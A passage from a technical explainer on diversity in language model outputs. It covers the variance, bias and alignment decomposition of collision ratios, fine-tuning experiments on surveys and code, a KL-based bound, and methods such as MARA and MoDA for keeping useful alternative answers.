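Variance measures how much the copies differ from one another, and squared bias measures how far their average is from the target, p. The alignment term is 2 Σ p(a) b(a), where b(a) is the average error in the probability of answer a. It is positive when the copies give too much probability to answers that are already common, and it is the only term that can be negative.

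The target in the animal example is 70% dogs. If the copies' share of dogs varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Copies' average share of dogs | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning does not inherently make a model more or less varied. Fine-tuned copies whose probabilities are right on average still look slightly collapsed, because an error toward one animal raises the collision probability (the chance that two samples match) by more than an equal error the other way lowers it. If the original model is too varied, its copies can be too varied as well.

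The team checked the formula by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that began with nearly even probabilities were over-dispersed after the smallest amounts of training data and mostly somewhat collapsed after larger amounts. Models that began with a preference for common tokens were collapsed, but even in those models the alignment term explained at most 31% of the gap, and variance and squared bias explained the rest.

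The team also fine-tuned the four models from their survey comparison on people's answers to the same three surveys. Each training example was one person's answer to one question. Once a model had trained on about 3,000 examples, its median collision ratio stayed within 10% of 1 in all twelve combinations of model and survey, whereas the untuned models' ratios had been as high as 2.92. The improvement persisted when the team compared the models with respondents they had left out of training.

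Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could move a model further from human variety. For the model that had started closest, the ratio rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it recovered. A developer who stopped after a few hundred examples might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning causes collapse. The medians describe a typical question and demographic group, so some groups could still be far from their target.

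Fine-tuning on accepted human programs moved all the over-dispersed Qwen models and collapsed Gemma models closer to a ratio of 1. This held when the team compared the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

The bound on the gap in collision probability explains why enough data must eventually work. Collision probability, the chance that two samples match, is an average over pairs of samples, so it can't differ between two distributions by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. The KL divergence for two independent samples is twice that for one, so the factors of two cancel and the bound is √KL(p‖q). The same argument works for average similarity.

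This guarantee is weak when the target is very varied. If the target has D effective answers and the KL divergence is ε, the model has at least D/(1 + D√ε) of them. With ε = 0.01, the model is guaranteed at least 1.47 effective animals when the target has 1.72, but only about 9 effective answers when the target has 100. Guaranteeing 90 of those 100 would require a divergence of roughly one in a million. The model's actual variety may be much higher than the bound, but a low training loss alone isn't enough to prove that it has kept many rare answers.

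Fine-tuning on more data restores variety only if the data is varied. Springer and colleagues found that training on more instruction examples made their models less diverse, because the examples covered a narrower range of content than the pretraining text. Narrow data also explains Olmo 3's early loss of variety. Even when fine-tuning restores variety, later preference tuning could undo the benefit by making common answers more common.

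Springer and colleagues try to preserve the range of content from pretraining. They add a short description of topic, domain and other features to the start of each pretraining document. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write a good answer for a given description but is not trained to predict the description itself. In use, the model first generates a description, which should be as varied as in pretraining, and then an answer to match. They report up to six times less collapse than with ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to the base model. The drawback is that a developer has to annotate the pretraining text and train on it from the beginning, so the method cannot repair an existing model.

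### Which variety protects against change

A model that matches a population's answers also reproduces the ones that are out of date. The General Social Survey data that Skobelev and colleagues used covers 1972 to 2024. Suppose 30% of respondents supported a policy in the first half of that period and 70% in the second, with equal numbers of respondents in each half. A model that matched the pooled answers perfectly would put support at 50%, which is wrong for today. Its answers would be over-dispersed relative to current opinion, even though its collision ratio against the pooled data would be exactly 1. Adding more answers would fix this only if they were newer.

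A high diversity score also doesn't guarantee useful alternatives. Variety protects against a change only if it includes an answer that could become right. A model that chooses evenly among 20 versions of approach A has 20 effective answers, but it fails on every problem that needs approach B. A model that uses a single version of A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time has only 1.22 effective answers, yet it has a 95% chance of trying B within 29 attempts.

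Each method preserves different answers. MARA keeps those whose current reward is high enough, Soft Preference Learning keeps those that some raters already like, and human examples keep what people said when asked. Variety matters more for strategies than for facts, because a strategy that is acceptable now may later become the best one, whereas a developer can supply a new fact such as a changed tax rate.

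Keeping such an option lowers the model's success rate for as long as nothing changes. In the earlier example, a change cuts A's success rate from 60% to 30% and raises B's from 40% to 70%. If MARA treated the initial success rates as rewards, a threshold of 50% would exclude B. A threshold of 35% would include both and make them equally likely, so the model would solve 50% of problems both before and after the change. Before the change, that is 10 points lower than using A alone.

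If a developer can check directly for the change, they give up less by training the model to use B on request and keeping A as the default. MoDA's optional roles allow this if at least one role has learned an approach like B. But MoDA's training rewards distance between answers, which doesn't ensure that any of them would work under new conditions, so a developer would have to test the roles on simulated changes.
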